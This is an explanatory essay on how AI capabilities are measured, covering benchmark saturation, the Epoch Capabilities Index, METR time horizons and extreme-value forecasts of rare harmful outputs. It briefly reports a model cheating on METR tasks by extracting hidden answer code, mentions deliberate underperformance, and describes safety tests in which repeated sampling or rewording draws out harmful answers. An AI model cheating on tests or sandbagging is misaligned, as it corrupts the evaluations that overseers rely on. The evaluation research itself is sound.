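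Questions with numerical answers can have the same problem. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a small open-weight model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model had 8,192 attempts at each problem and solved every one at least once. If the 30 values were equally likely, blind guessing would have a 97% chance of finding the right answer within 100 attempts. FrontierMath is much less vulnerable to guessing, because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

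Dragoi and colleagues suggest also counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On a set of mathematics problems unlike those used for training, the same open-weight model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After one kind of further training, the figures rose to 33.6% and 23.3%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends another remedy, keeping k (the number of attempts) between 2 and 32, because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to end in the right answer.

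Even when a success isn't due to luck, it is useful only if someone can recognise it. A hacker can try 50 break-ins and keep the one that works, but a patient given 50 pieces of medical advice would find it harder to pick out the best. In AISI's runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also counted only the model's first or last answer instead of its best, and solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

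### When more compute doesn't help

A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because testers may have added the wrong kind of help. In AISI's data, the clearest apparent plateau was on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. Scores rose by only 0.3 points when the budget went from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, but the models used little of the extra budget. At least 99.5% of unsolved runs were stopped automatically because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer.

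McFadyen and colleagues then calculated that splitting the same total budget across ten separate attempts would raise the share of questions with at least one answer that scored above the median from 50% to 78%. A separate check indicated that inconsistent grading did not cause the increase. The plateau therefore depended on letting each model work in one long run. On FrontierMath, however, the three newest models did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

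Longer runs can also stop improving results on open-ended tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked how good agents' solutions were as they used more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then slowed down, and eventually did worse than independent attempts, while human contestants kept improving.

Cost limits how many tokens testers can give a model. At 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, so 100 tasks with five runs each would cost around $5,000 per model. That was manageable, but success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the last. By August 2026 some evaluations needed hundreds of millions of tokens, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduced a tool that stops testing where the estimates are already precise or stable enough.

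A fixed model seems to have limits. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. But *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some recent models keep improving well beyond the most compute they used on any single task during training, so testers can't assume that performance will level off within that amount.

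The case for a real limit is stronger when several changes all fail to help. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher replaced METR's general-purpose scaffolds with ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Neither made a significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in only 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. Raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens also barely changed its time horizon. These results make a poor scaffold or a small budget an unlikely explanation for Opus 4.5's failures on those tasks, though other tools, more attempts or further training might still help. A model may also underperform deliberately, which would look like a ceiling. In GPT-5's case, an automated review of its reasoning suggested that this was unlikely, according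 to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

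## Do harder tests and common scales show capability still rising?

If more time, better tools and repeated attempts leave two models tied, a harder test of the same skill may still separate them. Suppose the models score 95% and 98% on a 198-question test. The gap is 1.6 standard errors, so they count as tied, but the second model is almost one unit ahead on a logistic scale of ability. On a test of the same length that is four units harder, the models would score about 26% and 47%, a gap of more than four standard errors. A test eight units harder would be too hard to separate them, because they would score only 0.6% and 1.6%.

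When SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, appeared in September 2025, the best score on it was 23.3%, while the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. Over the next eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 80.3%, a gain of 2.6 logistic units. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was only 0.35 units in the six months when it seemed to level off. Some of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, but they were broken from the start, so they can't explain the rise unless later models had learned the answers.

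Two later versions of the puzzle test ARC-AGI are a less clear case. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best score had passed 80% by February 2026. The following month, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal by trying things. People could solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at release.

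Part of that drop comes from the scoring rule. The score for a level depends on the squared ratio of a person's action count to the model's, so a model that completes a level in ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% on it. The games also require exploration, which the grid puzzles did not. ARC-AGI-3 therefore differs from the earlier test in more than difficulty.

A lower score on a new test may mean only that the old one was too easy to show differences between strong models. It may also mean the models had learned a narrow skill, such as solving grid puzzles, that doesn't carry over to other tasks. To find out which, testers can write items in the new format at the old level of difficulty. A model should do about as well on these as on the old test unless its skill is narrow. If only the difficulty has changed, the model that led on the old test should lead on the new one by about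 the same number of units. A quick rise in scores after the new test's release is weaker evidence of general ability, because developers may have trained their models on that kind of task.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of work in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but people who build new tests usually want a low first score. Only the scores of later models can show whether models are still improving.

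### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Each new benchmark starts its own count from near zero, so a chart of any single one covers only a few years of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the general ability index from Epoch AI, joins dozens of benchmarks into one scale. It uses the two-parameter model from item response theory, but treats each whole benchmark as a single item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

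where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the published scores together.

Models that took more than one benchmark hold the scale together. Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

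If the old benchmark's difficulty is set at 0 and both slopes at 1, model A has a capability of 0 and model B has a capability of 2. B's score of 27% on the new benchmark puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. Model C is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The method therefore puts C four units above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

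The answer depends on the slopes. If the new benchmark has a slope of 2, its difficulty is 2.5 and C is only three units ahead of A. One shared model isn't enough to determine which slope is right, but a second one is. For example, a model with a capability of 1, which scores 73% on the old benchmark, should score 12% on the new one if the slope is 1 and about 5% if the slope is 2. A common scale therefore needs substantial overlap between tests, but the ECI draws on roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

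The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI currently gives GPT-5 a score of 150, while an earlier version of the index gave it 2.7. Each score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other models' scores on the same version.

The index has kept rising, and recent work suggests that it is rising faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic required METR to leave some of the evidence out of its public report.

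The speed-up also depends on which models are on the graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with only the public models, then only the Opus models, and then the largest model family available at each date. A single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. This speed-up is smaller than the headline figure, and the fit treats part of the rise as a one-off gain from a bigger model.

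### The order of the models and the size of the gaps

Critics of such indexes accept that they rank models reasonably well, but object that the size of the gaps between models comes largely from statistical assumptions. On an interval scale, such as temperature, equal steps always stand for equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores don't have this property, so an index has to derive the distances between models from a link function, the assumed curve between ability and score.

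Take three models that score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same flawless benchmark. Three common link functions give these distances between them:

| Link function | From 50% to 90% | From 90% to 99% | Second step compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 units | 2.40 units | 9% larger |
| Normal (probit) | 1.28 units | 1.04 units | 18% smaller |
| Complementary log-log | 1.20 units | 0.69 units | 42% smaller |

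The units differ between rows, so only the last column can be compared across rows. All three curves put the models in the same order, but if the models came out a year apart, the logistic curve would show progress speeding up slightly and the other two would show it slowing down.

Overlapping benchmarks can partly test the choice of link function, the curve that relates capability to score. If the curve is right, the estimated distance between two models should be the same on an easy test and a hard one. But this check works only if the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in difficulty and slope. There is no strong reason to expect that of a quiz, a set of programming tasks and a video game. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the data determine little beyond the order of the models.

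School testing has had this problem for decades. Children of 8 and 14 can't usefully take the same mathematics test, so testing organisations give neighbouring year groups some questions in common and chain the results together, a method called vertical scaling. Whether the gap between strong and weak pupils then appears to widen or shrink with age depends on the statistical method used, and there is no agreed outside standard for choosing between methods. The results linking GPT-4 to the models of 2026 are chained together in the same way, but with far fewer test-takers.

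The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast an index rises. Since 2024 researchers have produced many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that developers of reasoning models concentrated on. The more of these tests an index contains, the faster it will rise for those models. Some of the acceleration since 2024 could therefore come from the change in tests, and two indexes that added such tests at about the same time don't independently confirm each other.

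Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of progress, but acknowledges that all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have deliberately sought improvement. Progress may not have sped up as much in skills that are harder to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out acceleration.

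The objection does not affect the question of whether models are still improving. A model that beats its predecessor on sound tests is higher on every scale that preserves order, whatever the link function. But a claim that progress has halved or doubled depends on distances on the scale, and the evidence for those is much weaker.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR tries to give the scale a meaningful unit by using human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which METR usually quotes at a 50% success rate. METR takes the geometric mean of skilled people's successful times on each task, gives the same tasks to a model, usually six times each, and fits a logistic curve:

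log(p / (1 − p)) = A − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, A is higher for more able models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(A/β) minutes.

For a model with a time horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%. The model should complete 86% of 15-minute tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes.

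The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people. A model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of succeeding on every task of that length. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

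In January, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks and found the same long-run trend as before, a doubling every 196 days. But in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described that set as nearly saturated too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that reached 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

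Cheating made the top of the scale even less certain. In June METR (2026) started to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating runs, so a single figure would have meant little.

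METR responded with harder tasks. In the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a longest time horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks whose answers can be checked. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with three- to fourfold at the older rate of one doubling every 196 days. In January, Cotra had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours, already allowing for some acceleration.

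Models did less well on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. They had still improved on the design task, where METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those grades can't be turned into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

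### How far the horizons depend on the analysis

Unlike the ECI's units, hours have a true zero and a natural meaning, but it isn't clear that they are units of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If hours measured ability directly, that seven-hour increase would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

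A different reading is that the exponential growth in time horizons partly reflects how long people take. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to multiply. A child still learning multiplication might need several times as long as an adult for a simple sum, and an adult without training might need weeks for an exam question that a mathematics student answers in an hour. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in time horizons.

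In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the link between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight-line relationship with a flexible curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others, but never fall.

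The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes a few minutes. So a model whose time horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

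To test whether the new curve was better, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions of their method did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curve.

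Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's graph, drawn on a logarithmic scale, may therefore show ability better than it shows task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which appears when the horizons are plotted against release dates and is not part of the statistical model.

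The flat stretch matters more for the future than for the past. METR's original tasks go up to about 30 hours, and longer tasks may not continue the straight line. If tasks that take people one week and four weeks were about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability could quadruple the time horizon. If difficulty rose steeply somewhere in that range, the horizon could appear to stall while ability kept growing at its usual pace. Researchers would then need to check whether a plateau in time horizons came from the AI or the test, just as with a plateau in scores.

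The human times are uncertain too. METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because it has no usable measurement for them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

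The trend is more reliable than the individual figures because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the published ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

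### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, so a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can take over three days of an employee's work. Jobs usually involve other people, unstated requirements and knowledge of what happened last month. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticised the tasks as unrealistic in January 2026, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

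The time a task takes people may not even predict its difficulty for AI outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which it poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects time horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

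Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. Naam used the models' ECI scores to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's measure, then compared these with the companies' own 80% horizons on research work. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. For the best models available on September 1, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

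Newsroom America relates that OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, so the direction of the gap is not in much doubt. Its size is less certain. Naam calculated the long horizons in the comparison from the ECI, not from METR measurements, so they depend on that index's assumptions about distances.

METR and the companies may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. In one comparison, METR's own engineers did tasks from their codebase about ten times as fast as outside contractors did. If the companies count how long a task takes an employee who knows the system, a two-hour benchmark task corresponds to an internal task of about 12 minutes. That could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap without any difference in what the model can do.

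Impossible tasks would widen the gap further, a criticism Naam discusses in an addendum. Suppose 15% of employees' requests can't be met by anyone, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With β = 0.6, as in the earlier example, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two-thirds. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfectly capable model would have no 80% horizon. Comparing 50% horizons would therefore be a fairer test of ability.

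Naam's claim about growth is harder to explain by differences in timing or a fixed share of impossible tasks, since these would shorten the internal horizons by a roughly constant factor without changing their doubling time. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, models are improving faster on checkable tasks than on the work their developers most want them to do. The evidence so far covers one company over four months, a period in which METR's trend predicts little more than one doubling.

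## How do statisticians estimate the limits of athletic performance?

Harder tests can show that models are still improving, but not how much improvement is left. Statisticians have studied the same question in sport, where the best possible result is also unknown. One way to estimate the limit is to plot a world record over time, such as the one for the marathon, and extend the curve, but this relies on very few data points because records are rarely broken. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, instead uses thousands of strong performances, most of which never broke a record.

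### The shape of the tail

Averages of large samples tend to follow a bell curve, whatever the individual data look like. A similar result holds for top performances. As Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory*, performances above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution for a very broad class of data. The chance that a performance above u also exceeds a higher level x is

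P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far the top performances spread out above the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly they thin out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), so each further step up cuts the number of performances by the same factor, without end. If ξ is positive, they thin out even more slowly. If ξ is negative, the bracket shrinks to zero at

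x = u − σ/ξ

This is the endpoint, the finite upper limit of the distribution.

Suppose 500 sprint performances are faster than u = 36 km/h, which is 10 seconds over 100 metres, and the scale is 0.34 km/h:

| Shape ξ | Expected number above 36.5 km/h | Expected number above 37 km/h | Limit | Time over 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 72 | 0.4 | 37.1 km/h | 9.69 s |
| −0.2 | 88 | 6 | 37.7 km/h | 9.55 s |
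| −0.1 | 102 | 15 | 39.4 km/h | 9.14 s |
| 0 | 115 | 26 | none | none |

Changing the shape parameter from −0.2 to −0.1 adds only 14 performances above 36.5 km/h, but it moves the limit by 0.41 seconds. That is more than the men's 100 m world record has fallen since 1968, when it was 9.95 seconds.

The shape is also hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Luca Zhou, 2026) gives its standard error as about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of performances above the threshold. With 500 performances and a shape of −0.2, the standard error is 0.036, so the true shape could plausibly be anywhere from −0.27 to −0.13. If the scale stays at 0.34, the limit could then be anywhere from 9.32 to 9.66 seconds. Estimating the scale at the same time narrows this range somewhat, because the two errors partly cancel.

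Analysts must also choose the threshold that determines how many of the top observations to use. Using too few makes the estimate noisy, while using too many biases it, because ordinary observations don't follow the tail formula. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, applied the theory to the ages of women who lived to 110 or more. They also advise testing whether the shape parameter is negative before quoting a limit.

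The usual estimate divides by the shape, so it becomes unstable when the shape is near zero. It can also give a limit that someone has already passed. In the sprint example, a shape of −0.3 gives a limit of 9.69 seconds, but Usain Bolt has run 9.58. Fraga Alves and colleagues avoid this by starting from the best observed result and adding a weighted sum of the gaps between the top results.

### The 100 metres

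Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used the annual best times of top sprinters from 1991 to 2023, with up to five times per athlete. They had 25,244 times from 5,618 men and 11,654 times from 2,528 women. They repeated the analysis with different thresholds, from the fastest 3% of times to the fastest 7%, and took the median result:

| | World record | Estimated limit | 95% bound |
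|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.58 s | 9.56 s | 9.49 s |
| Women | 10.49 s | 10.34 s | 10.20 s |

The estimated limit is a best guess, about as likely to be too slow as too fast, so a time of 9.55 seconds would not be very surprising, but a time below 9.49 would be. The women's bound is further from the record partly because there were fewer data for women.

Using several times per athlete makes the data set larger and shows how much the athletes differ. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 times and expects 50 to be above the threshold speed. If each time has the same 5% chance, the actual number will typically be off by about 7. Now suppose that 50 of the times belong to the fastest runners and have an 80% chance each, while the other 950 have a chance of about 1%. The expected number is still 50, but the actual number will typically be off by only about 4, because the same few people reliably produce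 the fast times. Sprinters do differ this much, and Einmahl and He found that accounting for these differences cut the variance of the estimated limit by about 35%.

Einmahl and He estimate how fast someone could run 100 metres "tomorrow", under present conditions, rather than what people might achieve after decades of better training or equipment. Conditions can change quickly, as they did in swimming. Full-body suits, which reduced drag by up to 35% in tests, came into use in 2008, and the sport's governing body banned them from the start of 2010. Spearing and colleagues found that the number of top-200 swims jumped during that period. A limit estimated from results up to 2007 would have applied only to swimmers in ordinary suits.

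### Weightlifting and the trouble with records

A sprinter's time directly measures how fast the sprinter ran, but an Olympic weightlifter's result also depends on which weights the athlete chose. Competitors get three attempts at the snatch, in which they raise the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which takes two movements. They declare the weight before each attempt, and only the heaviest successful lift in each counts. Someone who lifts 185 kg and then fails at 190 gets a result of 185, whether or not they could have lifted 188.

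*How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) estimates lifters' strength from 117,892 successful and failed attempts by 5,040 athletes between 2017 and 2026. Its model is close to the one-parameter model of item response theory, with the weight on the bar as the difficulty. It defines a lifter's capability as the weight at which a first attempt succeeds half the time. First attempts succeed 73% of the time at 2% below that weight and 88% of the time at 4% below.

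The weight a lifter chooses is evidence of their strength, whether or not the lift succeeds. After a successful first attempt, the second succeeds about six times in ten, whether the lifter adds 2 kg or 10 kg. If lifters picked the increase at random, the bigger jumps would fail much more often. They evidently add more when they have more strength in reserve, so Leonelli treated each declared weight as a rough measurement of the lifter's capability.

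The table compares this model's limits with those from a model that uses only each athlete's best lift at each competition. The limits are for men weighing 110 kg and women weighing 86 kg, and the records are the heaviest lifts since 2019 by people within 5 kg of those weights.

| | Record | Limit from best lifts only | Limit from all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, snatch | 200 kg | 212 kg | 206 kg |
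| Men, clean and jerk | 242 kg | 257 kg | 245 kg |
| Women, snatch | 127 kg | 150 kg | 143 kg |
| Women, clean and jerk | 161 kg | 180 kg | 187 kg |

For men, the best lifts alone give limits that are 6 and 12 kg higher, because luck stretches the top of the distribution. When a lifter's day ends with a success, the best lift is on average 0.6 to 2.0 kg above the lifter's capability, because the last attempt often has close to an even chance of success. When the day ends with a failure at a heavier weight, the best lift is on average 0.5 to 2.1 kg below it. These errors nearly cancel out over all lifters but not at the top, because 76–84% of the most outstanding 1% of best lifts came on days that ended with a success, compared with 39–49% of all best lifts.

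The women's clean and jerk shows the opposite pattern, but its estimates are the least certain. In the model, the probability that a finite limit exists is 94% for that lift, compared with more than 99.9% for both men's lifts.

Leonelli needed one assumption from outside the data, about how much a lifter's performance varies between attempts. Fitting this variation to the data gave an implausibly large value, about seven times the one that studies of strength testing support. That value would imply that records are lucky lifts by people who could do far more, and that the men's snatch has no limit. Leonelli therefore fixed the variation at a realistic level. Halving that level or raising it by half changes the estimated limits by at most 5 kg. The model seems to attribute slightly too much of the top results to luck, so the true limits may be a little higher than estimated.

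### Counting one champion thirty times

The same champions appear repeatedly among the top weightlifting results, some of them in more than thirty competitions. A simple analysis of the best lifts treats each appearance as a separate draw from the population. When Leonelli linked each lifter's results, the best lifts alone no longer showed clearly whether the men's lifts had a limit. The probability of a finite limit fell to 82% for the snatch and 79% for the clean and jerk. Adding the failed attempts and declared weights made the limit clear again.

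In the sprint study, repeated results by the same people made the estimate more precise because Einmahl and He define the limit as the best that any of the top athletes could do, and more races by those athletes help to locate it. Repeated results provide much less information about people who have yet to appear, so the number of different athletes matters more than the number of performances when estimating what future athletes could do.

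AI leaderboards have both problems. Developers often choose which result to publish, and the best of several runs is partly luck. When Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents repeatedly, they found that publishing only the best of ten runs would have overstated a model's usual score by roughly 1 to 3 points. Publishing every run, including the failures, would let others separate skill from luck, as Leonelli did. A developer's ten latest models are also more like one champion competing ten times than ten different athletes, so their scores aren't independent.

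### Why the method doesn't fit leaderboards

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a benchmark's attainable maximum may be lower. An analyst might hope to estimate that maximum with extreme value theory. If errors in the answer key cap scores at 94%, for example, the estimated endpoint of the models' scores should in principle be 94%.

In practice, scores that crowd together under a cap can produce almost any estimated shape. Zhou had four open-weight models continue 30,000 text prompts each and used a classifier to rate each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. For the top 5% of ratings, the estimated shapes were between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean the ratings had no upper limit. For the top 1%, one model's shape was −1.01, which would mean a hard limit. Zhou then converted the ratings to log-odds, a scale on which a rating of 1 becomes infinity. On that scale, the shapes for the top 1% were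 between −0.18 and 0, and the formula fitted the data well.

The same conversion would remove the cap from accuracy scores, but any limit below 100% would then depend on the assumed link between ability and score, as the distances between models do.

There are also far too few models. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers about 200, so the top 5% would be ten models. With an estimated shape of −0.2, the standard error would be about 0.25, so the true shape could be anywhere from −0.7, which would put the limit just above the best current model, to 0.3, which would mean there is no limit. The real uncertainty is even larger, because the standard error is calculated as if the ten models were unrelated, but they come from a handful of companies that use similar methods and data.

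Data from more models would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be a limit under present conditions. In sport, those conditions can stay much the same for decades. Each generation of AI models, however, uses more computing power and new training methods, so a limit estimated from one generation may not apply to the next.

### Many attempts by one model

Extreme value theory is better suited to predicting the best result one fixed model will produce in many attempts, because the conditions stay the same, testers can collect thousands of results, and the runs don't affect one another. The score should be open-ended, such as how many times faster a program runs after the model rewrites it.

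Suppose a model rewrites a program 10,000 times, and 500 of its versions run more than three times as fast as the original. If the scale is 0.4 and the shape is −0.25, the limit is 3 + 0.4/0.25, or 4.6 times as fast. The best of the 10,000 versions should be about 4.3 times as fast, and the best of a million about 4.5. Testers could reasonably conclude that more attempts are hardly worth the money. A different model, or the same one with better tools, might still get past 4.6.

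Even with a single model, small samples can mislead. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found that adding random noise to a model's input seemed to change the shape by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two shapes takes about 1,570 results above the threshold for each shape, or about 31,400 attempts each if the threshold is the top 5%.

An analyst who tries only one threshold can also find a difference between models that isn't real. When Zhou compared the four models at five thresholds, two of them appeared to have clearly different shapes at one threshold but not at the neighbouring ones.

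### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers have used extreme value theory to forecast how often a fixed model will behave badly. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, but users will send it billions, so the test will probably miss the most dangerous queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous those queries would be.

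For each test query, Jones and colleagues measured the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful answer. This probability is usually tiny, but it varies enormously between queries. They converted it to a score, −log(−log p), and assumed that the upper tail of the score distribution had a shape parameter of zero. A graph of the scores against the logarithm of the number of queries is then a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

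Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it has shrunk by a third. It shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | Chance for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
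| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Assuming that the shape parameter is zero avoids the need to estimate it, and ten scores are too few to estimate it reliably. But if the true line is curved, the forecast will be wrong, and the error will grow the further it extrapolates beyond the data.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

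Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the sample, and the queries in both came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

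### Better estimates and missing kinds of query

For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from the altered version, and corrected for how much the alteration had raised the chance of each one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) is a more recent study of models that testers can't access in this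 way.

Repeated attempts can greatly change the result of a safety test. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely response from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. With 10,000 attempts at each query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a query without changing its meaning could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

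Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded queries to accurately forecast the worst cases among the rest. But all the queries were versions of 309 originals, so both parts of the set probably contained versions of the same originals, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new queries.

Forecasts did much worse on messages from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied Jones and colleagues' method to prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations that were marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

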